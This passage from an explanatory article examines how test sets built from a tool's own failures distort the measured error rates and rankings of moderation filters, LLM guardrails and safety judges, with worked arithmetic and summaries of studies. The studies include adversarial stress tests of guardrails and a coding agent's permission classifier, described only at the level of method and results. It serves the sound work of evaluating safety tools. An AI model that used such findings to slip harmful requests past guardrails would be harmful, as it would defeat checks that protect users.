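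Underclaiming could also leave people unprepared for the good and bad effects of systems that work well. Bowman presents these harms as reasons for caution and doesn't measure them. Vendors could misuse his warning by calling any unwelcome result underclaiming. A precise description of the test is the best protection against both underclaiming and this misuse. Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or one like it.

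*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether guardrails respect what a user has authorised, has a good example of such wording. It describes its statistical summaries, which cover 40 scenarios written for the test, as applying to "this authored cohort rather than population failure rates".

### When the verdicts vary between runs

So far the tool has given the same verdict every time, but a guardrail built on a language model may not. Suppose such a guardrail is run on 10,000 harmful messages. On each run, it has a 2% chance of missing each of the 9,000 easy messages and a 60% chance of missing each of the 1,000 hard ones. The builder runs the guardrail once, keeps the messages it missed as a benchmark, and runs it again on those.

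| | Easy messages | Hard messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed on the first run (expected) | 180 | 600 | 780 |
| Missed again on the second run (expected) | 3.6 | 360 | 363.6 |

The guardrail's true miss rate on the pool is 7.8% (780 out of 10,000). Its miss rate on the benchmark is 100% on the run used to select the messages and about 47% (363.6 out of 780) on the second run. The second figure is lower because the guardrail missed many of the selected messages by chance on the first run. The builder should therefore score the guardrail on a new run, but even that result is about six times the true rate.

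If *w* again stands for the share of the pool that belongs to each kind of message and *m* for the miss rate on that kind, then

miss rate on a second run = (*w*₁*m*₁² + *w*₂*m*₂² + …) / (*w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + …)

The result depends on how unevenly the misses are spread across messages. If every message had the same 7.8% chance of a miss, the second run would miss 7.8% of the benchmark, and the selection would have made no difference. At the other extreme, a deterministic tool always misses the same messages, so it would miss 100% of the benchmark on every run. To learn how stable such a tool's failures are, a tester therefore has to change the messages, for example by rewording them.

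Real language models seem to fall between these extremes. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) compares ways of predicting how many programming problems a model will solve in all five runs. Across 16 models, predictions were off by about 34 percentage points when they assumed the same chance of success on every problem, and by about one to two points when they let the chance vary from problem to problem.

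*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that process mortgage applications, measures stability by giving models two versions of the documents for each question. An error on the first version made an error on the second 10.7 times as likely for Google's Gemini, and between 3.0 and 6.8 times as likely for the other models. *MortarBench* concludes that the overwhelming majority of errors come from consistent false beliefs rather than chance, but the ratio alone doesn't show this. The invented guardrail misses 46.6% of the messages it missed before and 4.5% of those it caught before, a ratio of about 10.3, yet more than half of its misses don't recur. *MortarBench*'s two versions also used different documents, so it didn't measure exact repeats.

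A builder who wants mostly stable failures can require several misses in a row. If the benchmark includes only messages that the invented guardrail missed three times, it will contain about 216 hard messages and almost no easy ones. On a fresh run, the guardrail will miss about 60% of them, which is the true miss rate on hard messages but not on the pool.

### When the gold labels are wrong

Selecting the items a tool appears to get wrong also selects items with wrong gold labels, and their share of the benchmark depends on how accurate the tool is. Suppose there are two possible labels, 2% of the gold labels are wrong, and the tool is right 95% of the time. Among 10,000 items, the tool misclassifies 490 of the 9,800 with correct labels and correctly classifies 190 of the 200 with wrong labels. Of its 680 apparent errors, 190, or 28%, are mistakes in the labels.

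The share of label mistakes grows as the tool improves:

| Tool's true accuracy | Real errors in the benchmark | Label mistakes in the benchmark | Share of label mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 980 | 180 | 16% |
| 95% | 490 | 190 | 28% |
| 98% | 196 | 196 | 50% |
| 99% | 98 | 198 | 67% |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 100% |

When the tool is as accurate as the labels, half of the benchmark consists of label mistakes. The last row strengthens Bowman's second premise, since even a perfect classifier would score 0% on a set of its apparent errors. Unless someone checks the labels, such a set doesn't prove that the tool has any weakness.

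The calculation assumes that the tool is as accurate on wrongly labelled items as on the rest. It may well be less accurate on them, because items that confuse annotators could confuse the tool too. If the tool were right about only 70% of the wrongly labelled items but still made 500 real errors overall, the benchmark would contain 140 label mistakes among 580 items, or 24%, which is only slightly lower than the original calculation gives.

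In *Beat the AI*, at least one of three checkers gave the expected answer to 88% of the questions written against the weakest model and 83% of those written against the strongest. This fits the pattern in the table, although some of the rejected questions may have been valid but too hard for the checkers.

Humanity's Last Exam has the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports wrong or physically impossible reference answers for 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the exam, the models' average accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on questions whose original wording or answer was faulty. The correction process used models for cross-checks, which may have inflated this gain by favouring answers that models tend to give.

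Rechecking the benchmark takes less work than rechecking the whole pool. In the 95% example, it means reading 680 items instead of 10,000. This would lower the estimated error rate on the pool from 6.8% to 4.9%, close to the true 5%. The remaining 0.1 points come from 10 items that both the tool and the gold label got wrong, which never entered the benchmark because the two agreed.

### Recovering the overall error rate

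A builder can also estimate the overall error rate from a hard test set, provided that the set contains successes as well as failures. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, start from the fact that overall performance is a sum over levels of difficulty:

overall performance = *p*(1)*R*(1) + *p*(2)*R*(2) + …

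Here *p*(*h*) is the share of items at difficulty level *h*, and *R*(*h*) is the system's performance on those items. The formula is a weighted average, like the one for the false negative rate, but with difficulty levels in place of kinds of comment. A hard test set has larger shares at the difficult levels. If the items within each level are still typical of that level, *R*(*h*) is the same as in the original data, and anyone who knows the original shares can use them in the formula to calculate the system's performance on that data.

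Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tested this on three image collections. They measured each image's difficulty by the average error of a range of other models and grouped the images into five levels. In one experiment, they built a hard set from equal parts random images and the hardest images available. An image classifier trained on data of this kind got 69.05% right on the hard set. From its results at each level, they calculated that it should get 76.42% on the original mix, and it got 76.69%.

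The method was less accurate when the selection had equal numbers of hard images from each category. For one small classifier of clothing pictures, the estimate was 78.75% and the actual figure was 74.97%. Selecting equal numbers can change the mix of categories within a level. If most of the hardest pictures are of shirts, for example, a balanced selection has too few shirts. Weighting the levels by their original shares can't correct for this, because the selected items are no longer typical of their level.

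Selecting a tool's own failures is a much more extreme case of the same problem. The tool's accuracy on such a set is 0% at every difficulty level, so the weighted sum is 0% whatever share each level has. To use the method on a moderation filter, a builder would have to grade the comments by something other than the filter's own errors, such as the errors of several unrelated classifiers. The builder could then take extra comments from the difficult levels, but would have to keep those that the filter gets right.

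Even a correct and very high miss rate on difficult items may have little effect on the overall rate. Suppose that 0.1% of the harmful messages a service receives are of a kind that its filter misses 80% of the time, and that it misses 5% of the rest. The overall miss rate is

0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.05 = 0.05075

or 5.075%. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, the same filter would miss 42.5%. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that a coding agent's permission classifier missed 70.3% of the actions it should have stopped among the 160 it judged in a stress test of deliberately ambiguous tasks, and they attribute the difference from the vendor's 17%, which according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* comes from 52 real cases, to a different workload.

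The shares can also change after the test. People who want to get harmful messages past a filter have a reason to use whatever works. If the difficult kind grew from 0.1% to 10% of harmful messages, the filter's overall miss rate would rise from about 5% to 12.5%, with no change in the filter. A weakness that hardly affects today's error rate can still be worth fixing, especially if others can easily discover it.

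## Comparing tools on a set built against one of them

Suppose two moderation filters, A and B, classify the same 1,000 comments. Each misclassifies 100 of them, including 40 that both get wrong, so each is 90% accurate. On a benchmark containing only the comments A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 60%, because B misclassified 40 of those 100 comments. If the benchmark contains only B's errors instead, the scores swap. The gap of 60 percentage points is a ranking artefact, a difference between tools' scores that comes from how the set was built and not from the tools' ability.

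In general,

B's score on A's errors = 1 − (errors that A and B share) / (all of A's errors)

This formula doesn't include B's total number of errors, so a filter much worse than A could still beat A. Even a coin toss between "hateful" and "acceptable" would correctly label about half of the items A got wrong.

### Filtering against several tools

A builder who wants to treat A and B equally could keep every comment that either of them got wrong. That makes 160 comments (100 + 100 − 40). Each filter gets 60 of them right and scores 37.5%, so they are tied again. Suppose a third filter, C, also makes 100 errors on the original 1,000 comments, 60 of them in the benchmark. C gets the other 100 benchmark comments right and scores 62.5%. It looks far better than A and B, but only because the benchmark leaves out the 40 comments that C alone got wrong.

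The table is based on the assumption that C shares 40 errors with A and 40 with B, and that all three filters get the same 20 comments wrong.

| Comments in the benchmark | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pool | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Errors of A | 100 | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Errors of A or B | 160 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Errors that A and B share | 40 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
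| Errors of A, B or C | 200 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Filtering against several tools is fair if the builder keeps the errors of every tool in the comparison. The benchmark then leaves out only the comments that all the tools got right, so each tool loses the same number of correct answers and the ranking is the same as on the full pool. A tool added later has an unfair advantage until the builder runs it on the whole pool and adds its errors to the benchmark.

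A test set can keep only the comments that every filtering tool got wrong, as Humanity's Last Exam did with its short-answer questions, but this works much less well for comparing tools. The filtering tools, A and B, both score 0%, so the set can't rank them, and C still has an advantage over both.

The builder could also rank only held-out tools, which took no part in choosing the examples. In the bias test by Baldini and colleagues, the held-out model, ALBERT, had the highest score of the four models, possibly in part because the set left out errors that only ALBERT makes. But some held-out tools may resemble the filtering tool more than others. If C makes 40 of A's 100 errors and D, an equally accurate filter, makes 80 of them, C scores 60% on those errors and D scores 20%.

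Some pairs of language models seem more alike than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models that had the same developer or architecture, were similar in size, or were more accurate. It was 97% for two closely related Llama models from Meta. The overlap in the formula is slightly different because it counts the errors two tools share, whether or not their wrong answers match. In a smaller, exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all failed on the same 6 of 46 science questions.

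### Eighteen filtering models and four datasets

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much a ranking of models depends on which model filters the test set. The team included Bowman, who argued that scores on a model's own failures don't measure ability. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 language models in turn, then tested all 18 on what remained. Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test natural language inference, and the other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense.

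The researchers adapted AFLite, which removes examples that simple classifiers predict easily, to filter only evaluation data. They trained the simple classifiers on training examples, then used the classifiers' predictions to decide which test examples to remove. They trained the tested models separately from the versions used for filtering, so no model was tested on a set built from its own exact errors, even when it was the same type of model as the filter.

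Stronger filtering models produced harder test sets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. Random guessing among the three labels would score about 33%. The two tests of common sense also became harder, but most models still did much better than chance.

The ranking of the 18 models changed with the filtering model. It changed most on MNLI and SNLI when the filtering model was strong. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though not always in the same order.

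Models fell furthest in the rankings when they shared a base model with the filter, meaning the general-purpose model before any training on the task. None of these models rose, and almost all dropped several places, except the weakest, which had little room to fall. Phang and colleagues did not test guardrails, but the same thing could happen to two guardrails built on one open model. Filtering a benchmark against one may make the other rank lower than it deserves.

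#### Whether noise explains the unstable rankings

Phang and colleagues suggest that the changes in rank may partly be noise. A strong filter removes most of the examples that models can solve, so they all score close to chance. On MNLI and SNLI, the models scored between about 35% and 45%, where a few more correct answers can move a model up several places. If 1,000 examples remained, for instance, a score of 40% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, while eighteen models spread evenly over ten points would be only about 0.6 points apart.

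*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports the same problem among language models that judge other models' answers. Where their scores were close, small differences produced large changes in rank.

Noise could also explain why the order was more stable on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores stayed further apart. But it can't easily explain the effect of a shared base model, since noise should have moved some models up. A builder could reduce noise by adding examples, but that would not remove a bias against models that resemble the filter.

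#### Disagreement among annotators

People had also disagreed about the remaining examples. Five annotators had labelled each test example in MNLI and SNLI, and at least three had to agree on the gold label, so average agreement can't fall below 60%. The table shows average agreement for the full test sets and for the examples left after filtering with four of the 18 models.

| Filtering model | Its accuracy on the full MNLI test | Agreement on remaining MNLI examples | Agreement on remaining SNLI examples |
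|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| MiniBERTa, smallest version | 60.2% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| BERT-Base | 82.7% | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.6% | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa, strongest version | 90.8% | 73.2% | 73.2% |

Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A comparison on such a set depends heavily on examples that another panel of annotators might have labelled differently. The researchers suggest collecting more labels for these examples and asking models to predict how people's answers are split, because accuracy counts every minority answer as wrong.

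#### Checks on examples that people wrote

The team ran smaller checks on Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA (the reading questions from *Beat the AI*), two datasets whose writers had tried to fool a model. Before testing, the team trained the models only on ordinary data for each task.

On the first round of Adversarial NLI, about half of the models scored at chance and the stronger ones did significantly better. On the second and third rounds, most models scored at chance and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, which had the same base as the filtering models in those rounds, scored well below chance. On AdversarialQA, questions written against stronger models were harder for all the models, and the filtering model again seemed to lose more accuracy than the others. Stronger models still tended to do better on both datasets.

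This evidence is more limited than the AFLite results, because only BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large were used to filter these datasets and also tested on them. Phang and colleagues therefore avoid strong conclusions about model-in-the-loop writing.

They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model to measure a set's difficulty. They also suggest filtering with several models, which might reduce the penalty for any one of them but would take more resources and still favour examples that people disagree about. In an abstract under the same title, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) report similarly unstable rankings with a third method, which makes small changes to existing examples.

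### A judicial exam filtered against one model

The models in that experiment are small by current standards. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) provides newer evidence from a bank of 11,990 multiple-choice questions for candidates for Ukraine's appeal courts. The filtering here had a different purpose, to remove questions that a model could answer from the four options alone by recognising which one sounded like real law. In one case, the right option allows a child under 14 to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one has "various everyday transactions", which is not a legal phrase.

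Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, the four options without the question, eight times per question, shuffling the options each time. Without shuffling, a model that always answers "A" would be right all eight times whenever the correct option came first. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku got right at least five times. If the options give no clue, each attempt has a 25% chance of success, and a question has a 2.7% chance of being removed. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 questions, while luck alone would produce about 0.2 such questions.

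This left 8,128 questions. Ovcharov then tested Haiku and twelve other models on them, again without showing the question text. Haiku scored 0.204, below the 0.25 expected from chance, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 0.515. Anyone who had looked only at Haiku's score would have concluded that the options no longer gave away the answers.

Haiku's score couldn't have shown this, because the filter had removed the questions that Haiku usually guessed correctly. On many of the remaining questions, Haiku tended to choose a wrong option, so it scored below chance. Ovcharov therefore kept the selecting model separate from the reported ones and used models that had no part in the selection to measure what the filter had missed.

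| Model | Score on discarded questions | Score on remaining questions | Score expected from position habits alone | Same answer as Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (filtering model) | 0.800 | 0.204 | 0.247 | – |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.789 | 0.515 | 0.250 | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.730 | 0.320 | 0.238 | 42.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.665 | 0.257 | 0.242 | 47.3% |
| Nova Pro | 0.645 | 0.232 | 0.246 | 50.4% |
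| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.337 | 0.292 | 0.287 | 18.2% |

All the scores in the table come from tests with the question hidden. This time each model saw the options once, in their published order, so a preference for one position could affect its score. Ovcharov therefore calculated what each model would score if it kept its usual mix of letters but ignored the text. Llama 3.1 8B answered "A" to 92% of the questions, and "A" was correct for 29% of them, which accounts for nearly all of its score of 0.292. Only GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 scored much higher than their mix of letters alone would give them. Of five models Ovcharov tested later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.493) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (0.349) also did.

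The filter found questions that other models could also guess easily. Eleven of the twelve models that took no part in the filtering scored between 0.518 and 0.789 on a sample of the discarded questions. Weighting each model's scores on the discarded and remaining questions by the size of each group suggests that Haiku would score about 0.40 on the whole bank and GPT-5.6 about 0.60. By these estimates, filtering cut Haiku's score roughly in half but GPT-5.6's by only about a seventh.

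The overlap arithmetic may explain part of this difference. GPT-5.6 agreed with Haiku less often than any other model except Llama 3.1 8B, and it also had the smallest gap between discarded and remaining questions. Among the eleven models that responded to the options, those that agreed with Haiku more often tended to have larger gaps (correlation of 0.58). Ovcharov treats this as an observation to test further because it rests on so few models.

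The models may also have scored highly because they had memorised the exam, which has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. Neither model was better at guessing the answers to the questions it could reproduce. This makes memorisation less likely to be the main cause, but Ovcharov could not settle the question without an equally strong model trained before the exam was published.

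The study is a single-author preprint covering one exam and one filtering model. It shows that filtering against one model can fail to protect against another, but not that it always does. The problem also depends on the format of the options. On a set of Swiss law questions whose options only refer to numbered statements, such as "i and iii", GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.228 without seeing the question. For exams whose options can stand alone, Ovcharov advises filtering with several models from different vendors and accepting that fewer questions will remain.

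### Keeping what the filtering models got right

Some builders do the reverse and keep items that models handled correctly, which favours the tool used for filtering. In the invented example, A would score 100% on a set of the 900 comments it got right. B would score 93.3%, because it makes 60 of its errors on those comments.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JMedEthicBench*, used this kind of rule to build a Japanese test of whether language models refuse unethical medical requests. They ran 3,350 candidate questions through five models and kept the 1,935 that at least two refused to answer. Refusal is the desired response, so models from the same families as those five might have an advantage. The team then used language models to turn the questions into longer conversations and scored each tested model's replies from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest).

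To check for filtering bias, Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five filtering families with three models from other developers. The 15 averaged about 7.3 and the other three averaged 6.17. The difference was not statistically significant in a rank-based test (p = 0.30), and the team concludes that the pattern reflects real differences in safety.

The statistical evidence for this conclusion is weak. With only three outside models, the test could easily miss a real advantage of one point. The team also estimated the difference in average scores by repeatedly resampling the models, which gave a range of 0.03 to 2.11 points. That range just excludes zero, which suggests a difference but doesn't show whether filtering caused it.

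Liu and colleagues offer three further arguments:

- **Only two families stand out.** The Claude and GPT models average 8.81 and 8.75, while the other three filtering families average between 5.62 and 6.27. Without Claude and GPT, the filtering families average 5.96, slightly below the outsiders. This is evidence against a large advantage shared by all five families. But Claude and GPT may have gained more than the others from the filter, and leaving out the two highest-scoring families would hide that.
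- **The one exact match did not come first.** Claude Sonnet 4 was both a filtering model and a tested model. It scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1 at 9.36. Opus may simply be safer, however, so the comparison can't show what Sonnet would have scored on a set that it had not helped to choose.
- **Models did no better on conversations written by their own family.** Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference, and Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations that a Claude model had written, after adjusting for each model's average and each question's difficulty. This concerns who wrote the conversations and not which questions passed the filter. It also suggests that the choice of models used to build the benchmark did affect the scores, by about as much as the gap between the 15 models and the outsiders.

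The filter may still have had little effect on the final ranking. It used single questions, while the benchmark uses three-turn conversations, and a model that refuses a direct question may not refuse the same request later in a conversation. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out a remaining bias and recommend that people or unrelated models check the questions in future.

The team could use the original refusals for a more direct test. It could rebuild the question set five times, ignoring a different filtering model's refusals each time, and check whether models from that model's family score lower on the new set. The team could also apply Ovcharov's comparison of discarded and remaining questions if it wrote conversations for a sample of the 1,415 rejected questions.

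### Giving every tool the same cases

Researchers can avoid selecting cases against one tool by drawing them without looking at any tool's answers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, which compares Jev, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe AI, with five general-purpose language models acting as safety judges and with purpose-built classifiers from Meta. Jev's customers define the questions, and it returns probabilities as answers. The team works at Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory, not at TypeSafe AI.

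For each task, Li and colleagues drew 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases from public data and gave the same cases to every tool that could do the task. Jev received the text in its normal input field, while the language models received the same text between markers, after a prompt that restated Jev's questions. They applied the same decision thresholds to the probabilities from Jev and the language models. The table shows the share of cases each tool flagged when nobody was trying to manipulate it.

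| Tool | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Phishing emails | Legitimate emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 62% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 61% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 79% | 1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 77% | 1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 81% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | not tested | not tested | 52% | 10% |

GLM-5.2 caught about as many harmful requests as Jev but wrongly flagged far fewer harmless ones. The confidence intervals for their false positive rates, 4% to 15% for GLM-5.2 and 19% to 36% for Jev, do not overlap. No tool's answers influenced which cases were selected, so the selection can't have produced this gap by favouring one tool's errors.

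But using the same threshold does not make the tools equally strict. Jev calculates its probabilities directly, whereas the language models wrote theirs as part of an answer, so 0.5 may mean different things. Jev flagged no legitimate emails at the threshold used for phishing, and a lower threshold might have caught more phishing without many false alarms. The questions and thresholds for harmful requests also came from TypeSafe AI's own guide for Jev, which could have given it an advantage.

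The phishing results also show how much a targeted benchmark could distort this comparison. Jev missed 38 of the 100 phishing emails, so it would score 0% on a benchmark made only of those 38. GLM-5.1 missed about 19 emails, so it would score at least about 50% even if Jev missed all of those too. GPT-5.6 Sol missed 39, one more than Jev, but could score anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on how many misses the two share.

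## How the authors' knowledge and choices shape the set

The people who build a test set write the examples or choose where to collect them, and they decide what counts as harmful. Authorship bias is the systematic slant they give the set. It can make a classifier look better or worse than it is, even if the builders never look at the classifier's answers.

The people who write a benchmark can shape it in four ways. They may know how the classifier works and aim at its particular weaknesses. There may be so few of them that the set mostly reflects their habits. They may earn a reward each time the classifier fails. Or they may have an interest in the overall result, for example because they sell the classifier.

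### Knowledge of how the tool works

Suppose an employee knows that a moderation filter's training data contained no Welsh, and writes 100 hateful comments in Welsh. The filter misses most of them. This is a real weakness, but a test made of these comments would greatly exaggerate how much it matters on a website where nearly everyone writes in English.

Outsiders can gain similar knowledge by trial and error. When Bartolo and colleagues had crowd workers write reading questions against three models, the workers saw the model's answer to each question and could try again. The team later sorted 100 questions from each set by the skills needed to answer them. Comparison questions made up 11% of the sample written against BiDAF, the weakest model, but 1% of the BERT sample and 3% of the RoBERTa sample.

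According to Bartolo and colleagues, this is probably because BiDAF was worse at comparisons. They also tested the models on DROP, another reading dataset, where 60% of the questions they sampled involved a comparison. BiDAF scored 8.6 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, BERT 28.9 and RoBERTa 39.4. With samples of 100, the difference between 1% and 3% means little, but the difference between 1% and 11% is unlikely to be chance. Someone who saw only the BiDAF set might think that comparisons were a major problem for reading models in general.

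Practice with the model also affects the examples people write. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* describes a project in which workers wrote ten sentences in a row about the same passage. The team chose this format because it helped the workers understand the model's behaviour, and found that the examples became more difficult as a result.

### A narrow group of writers

Every writer has favourite words, topics and sentence patterns. If a few people write most of a test set, a classifier's score depends heavily on how well it handles those habits. The score will probably be too high if the same people also wrote the classifier's training data.

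Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, looked for this effect in three datasets written by crowd workers. MNLI, the natural language inference dataset, had 380 writers for 402,517 examples. Of the two multiple-choice tests, OpenBookQA had 84 writers for 5,457 questions and CommonsenseQA had 132 for 11,096.

Adding the writer's identity to each example raised a BERT model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been due to chance (p = 0.12).

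Next, they trained the model to identify the five most productive writers in each dataset from the text alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA. It scored below 0.5 on MNLI, where the work was spread over more people.

Finally, Geva and colleagues tested the model on writers whose work was missing from its training data. For OpenBookQA, they used five groups of five writers. Accuracy for every group was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on random test sets of the same size, though the exact figures are uncertain because each group had written only about 44 to 131 questions. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

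The unseen writers might have written harder questions. To check this, the team took each of the most productive writers in turn and moved 10% to 30% of that person's questions from the test set to the training set, keeping the training set the same size. If the questions were inherently hard, training on a few of them should have made little difference. Instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, though it barely changed on MNLI.

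Much of the difficulty in the two smaller datasets therefore came from unfamiliarity with the writer. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned the writer's style or the kinds of question they liked to ask, but either way, a test written by one person would be a poor guide to the tool's performance.

### Payment for fooling the tool

Suppose the invented filter lets through a sarcastic comment that half of all readers would call hateful. A writer who earns a bonus for each of the filter's mistakes has a reason to label the comment hateful. If the filter had flagged it, the writer would have had a reason to label it acceptable. On debatable items, the bonus thus pushes the gold label away from the filter's answer, which can create new labelling mistakes in addition to the existing ones that selection concentrates.

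The workers in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* wrote sentences that either followed from a passage or did not. Those who worked against a model received a bonus when a sentence fooled it and other workers confirmed the label. The checkers did not see the writer's label, and nobody could both write and check. A sentence passed if the first three checkers agreed, or if they split and two more labels brought the agreement to four out of five.

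This check removes many debatable examples but not all of them. If each checker independently agrees with the writer with probability *p*, the chance that the checkers confirm the writer's label is

*p*³ + 3*p*⁴(1 − *p*)

The first term covers three agreements in a row. The second covers a two-to-one split followed by two more agreements.

| Share of people who agree with the writer | Chance of confirmation |
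|---|---|
| 95% | 98% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 50% | 22% |

If 30% of people would agree with the model about a sentence, the sentence still passes more than half the time, and the test then counts the model's answer as simply wrong.

The project's figures are consistent with this problem but don't prove it. Three groups of workers wrote 11,000 sentences each. Checking removed 30% of the sentences from workers who saw no model, 35% from those who wrote against a fixed model, and 37% from those who wrote against a model that the team kept updating. Debatable labels could explain the difference, but so could more demanding sentences, since sentences averaged 10.1 words in the group without a model and 12.1 in the group with the updated one.

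Writers who had to fool a model also apparently left fewer of the habitual clues that make a test too easy. A classifier given only their sentences, without the passages, guessed the label correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 75.4% when people wrote without a model.

### An interest in the result

A vendor can make a test easier for its own classifier, without changing any labels, by concentrating on the types of harm that its training data covered and leaving out others. A competitor has an incentive to make the test harder. Independent auditors have no product to defend, but they may get more attention for finding a dramatic failure than a modest one.

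*Yuvion LLM* (2026) is a clear case of one developer building both sides. A team at the Chinese company Alibaba trained a family of safety models and also built a test of how well they recognise disguised harmful content. The test covers five areas, including gambling and fraud, pornography, and spam. It was made as follows:

1. The team collected texts from Alibaba's real business cases and used a language model to pick out those in which someone had clearly disguised the content.
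2. An automated system rewrote these texts in new ways while trying to preserve their meaning.
3. Five professional moderators labelled the results. Two people labelled each item, and a third settled disagreements.

For newly rewritten texts, the team multiplies the share that get past the model by a score for how well they keep their original meaning. The published figure is 100 minus the result. If 30% got through with a meaning score of 0.8, the result would be 24% and the published figure would be 76. A separate language model scores the meaning, and rewrites that people can no longer read count as zero. The meaning score prevents credit for turning harmful texts into harmless or unreadable ones.

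The largest model, Yuvion-32B, scored 79.4 on this part and 94.2 on the part with more established expressions, beating every competitor on both. Its main advantage, which the careful labelling can't remove, is that the team that built the test also trained the model on similar kinds of disguised texts. The test therefore largely measures a skill that the model was trained in and its competitors may not have been.

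Yuvion-32B led OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by about the same margin on tests written by other people as on in-house tests. On public content-safety datasets, Yuvion-32B scored 78.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 72.2, a difference of 6.0 points. On Alibaba's internal tests of moderation work, the scores were 86.1 and 80.6, a difference of 5.5 points. This suggests that Yuvion's advantage is not due only to the use of in-house tests, although the two scores use different measures and the training data may also have resembled the public datasets.

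### Ten guardrails and 145 new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. A diagram shows detection rates of 54% to 91% on the public prompts and 3% to 50% on the new ones. The table of results for individual guardrails shows 51% to 91% on the public prompts and 24% to 51% on the new ones. The 3% appears to be the average across all the guardrails for one category of 28 prompts.

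These figures are also accuracies, not detection rates, because they include harmless prompts that the guardrail should let through. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only ten of the 145 new ones were. Letting nearly everything through therefore raises a guardrail's accuracy much more on the public set than on the new one. The last two columns below remove this effect. They are estimated from the published totals, assuming that each guardrail did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

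| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 91% | about 30% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | about 33% | about 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | about 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | about 48% |

Most of the 26-point gap disappears for LlamaGuard-3-8B, but the gap remains for Qwen3Guard-8B and far exceeds the margin of error of about eight points for the new prompts.

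Young recommends ranking guardrails by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts, but a small loss is not enough to recommend a guardrail. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B would rank first, yet it was wrong on about half of all harmful prompts and a third of harmless ones. A program that flagged prompts at random would lose no accuracy on new prompts.

#### Three explanations for the gap

Young suspects that developers trained their guardrails on the public prompts, but acknowledges the study can't prove it. One of the public collections dates from 2022 and 2023, so developers had plenty of time to use it.

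The new prompts may also be harder. Many put a harmful request in a plausible professional setting and avoid openly harmful language. A guardrail could do badly on such prompts even if it had not been trained on any of the public ones.

A third possibility, which Young notes, is that the new prompts lean towards styles of attack that their author expected to work. The author also decided what a guardrail should refuse. Some of the examples printed in the paper concern a shop's own return policy, which a general-purpose guardrail has little reason to enforce. The annotators agreed closely on the labels (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but people with different instructions might have labelled the prompts differently.

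A better test would vary these things separately. Several new groups of writers could each produce two batches of unpublished prompts, one following the instructions behind the public datasets and one following Young's. The scores in this example are invented:
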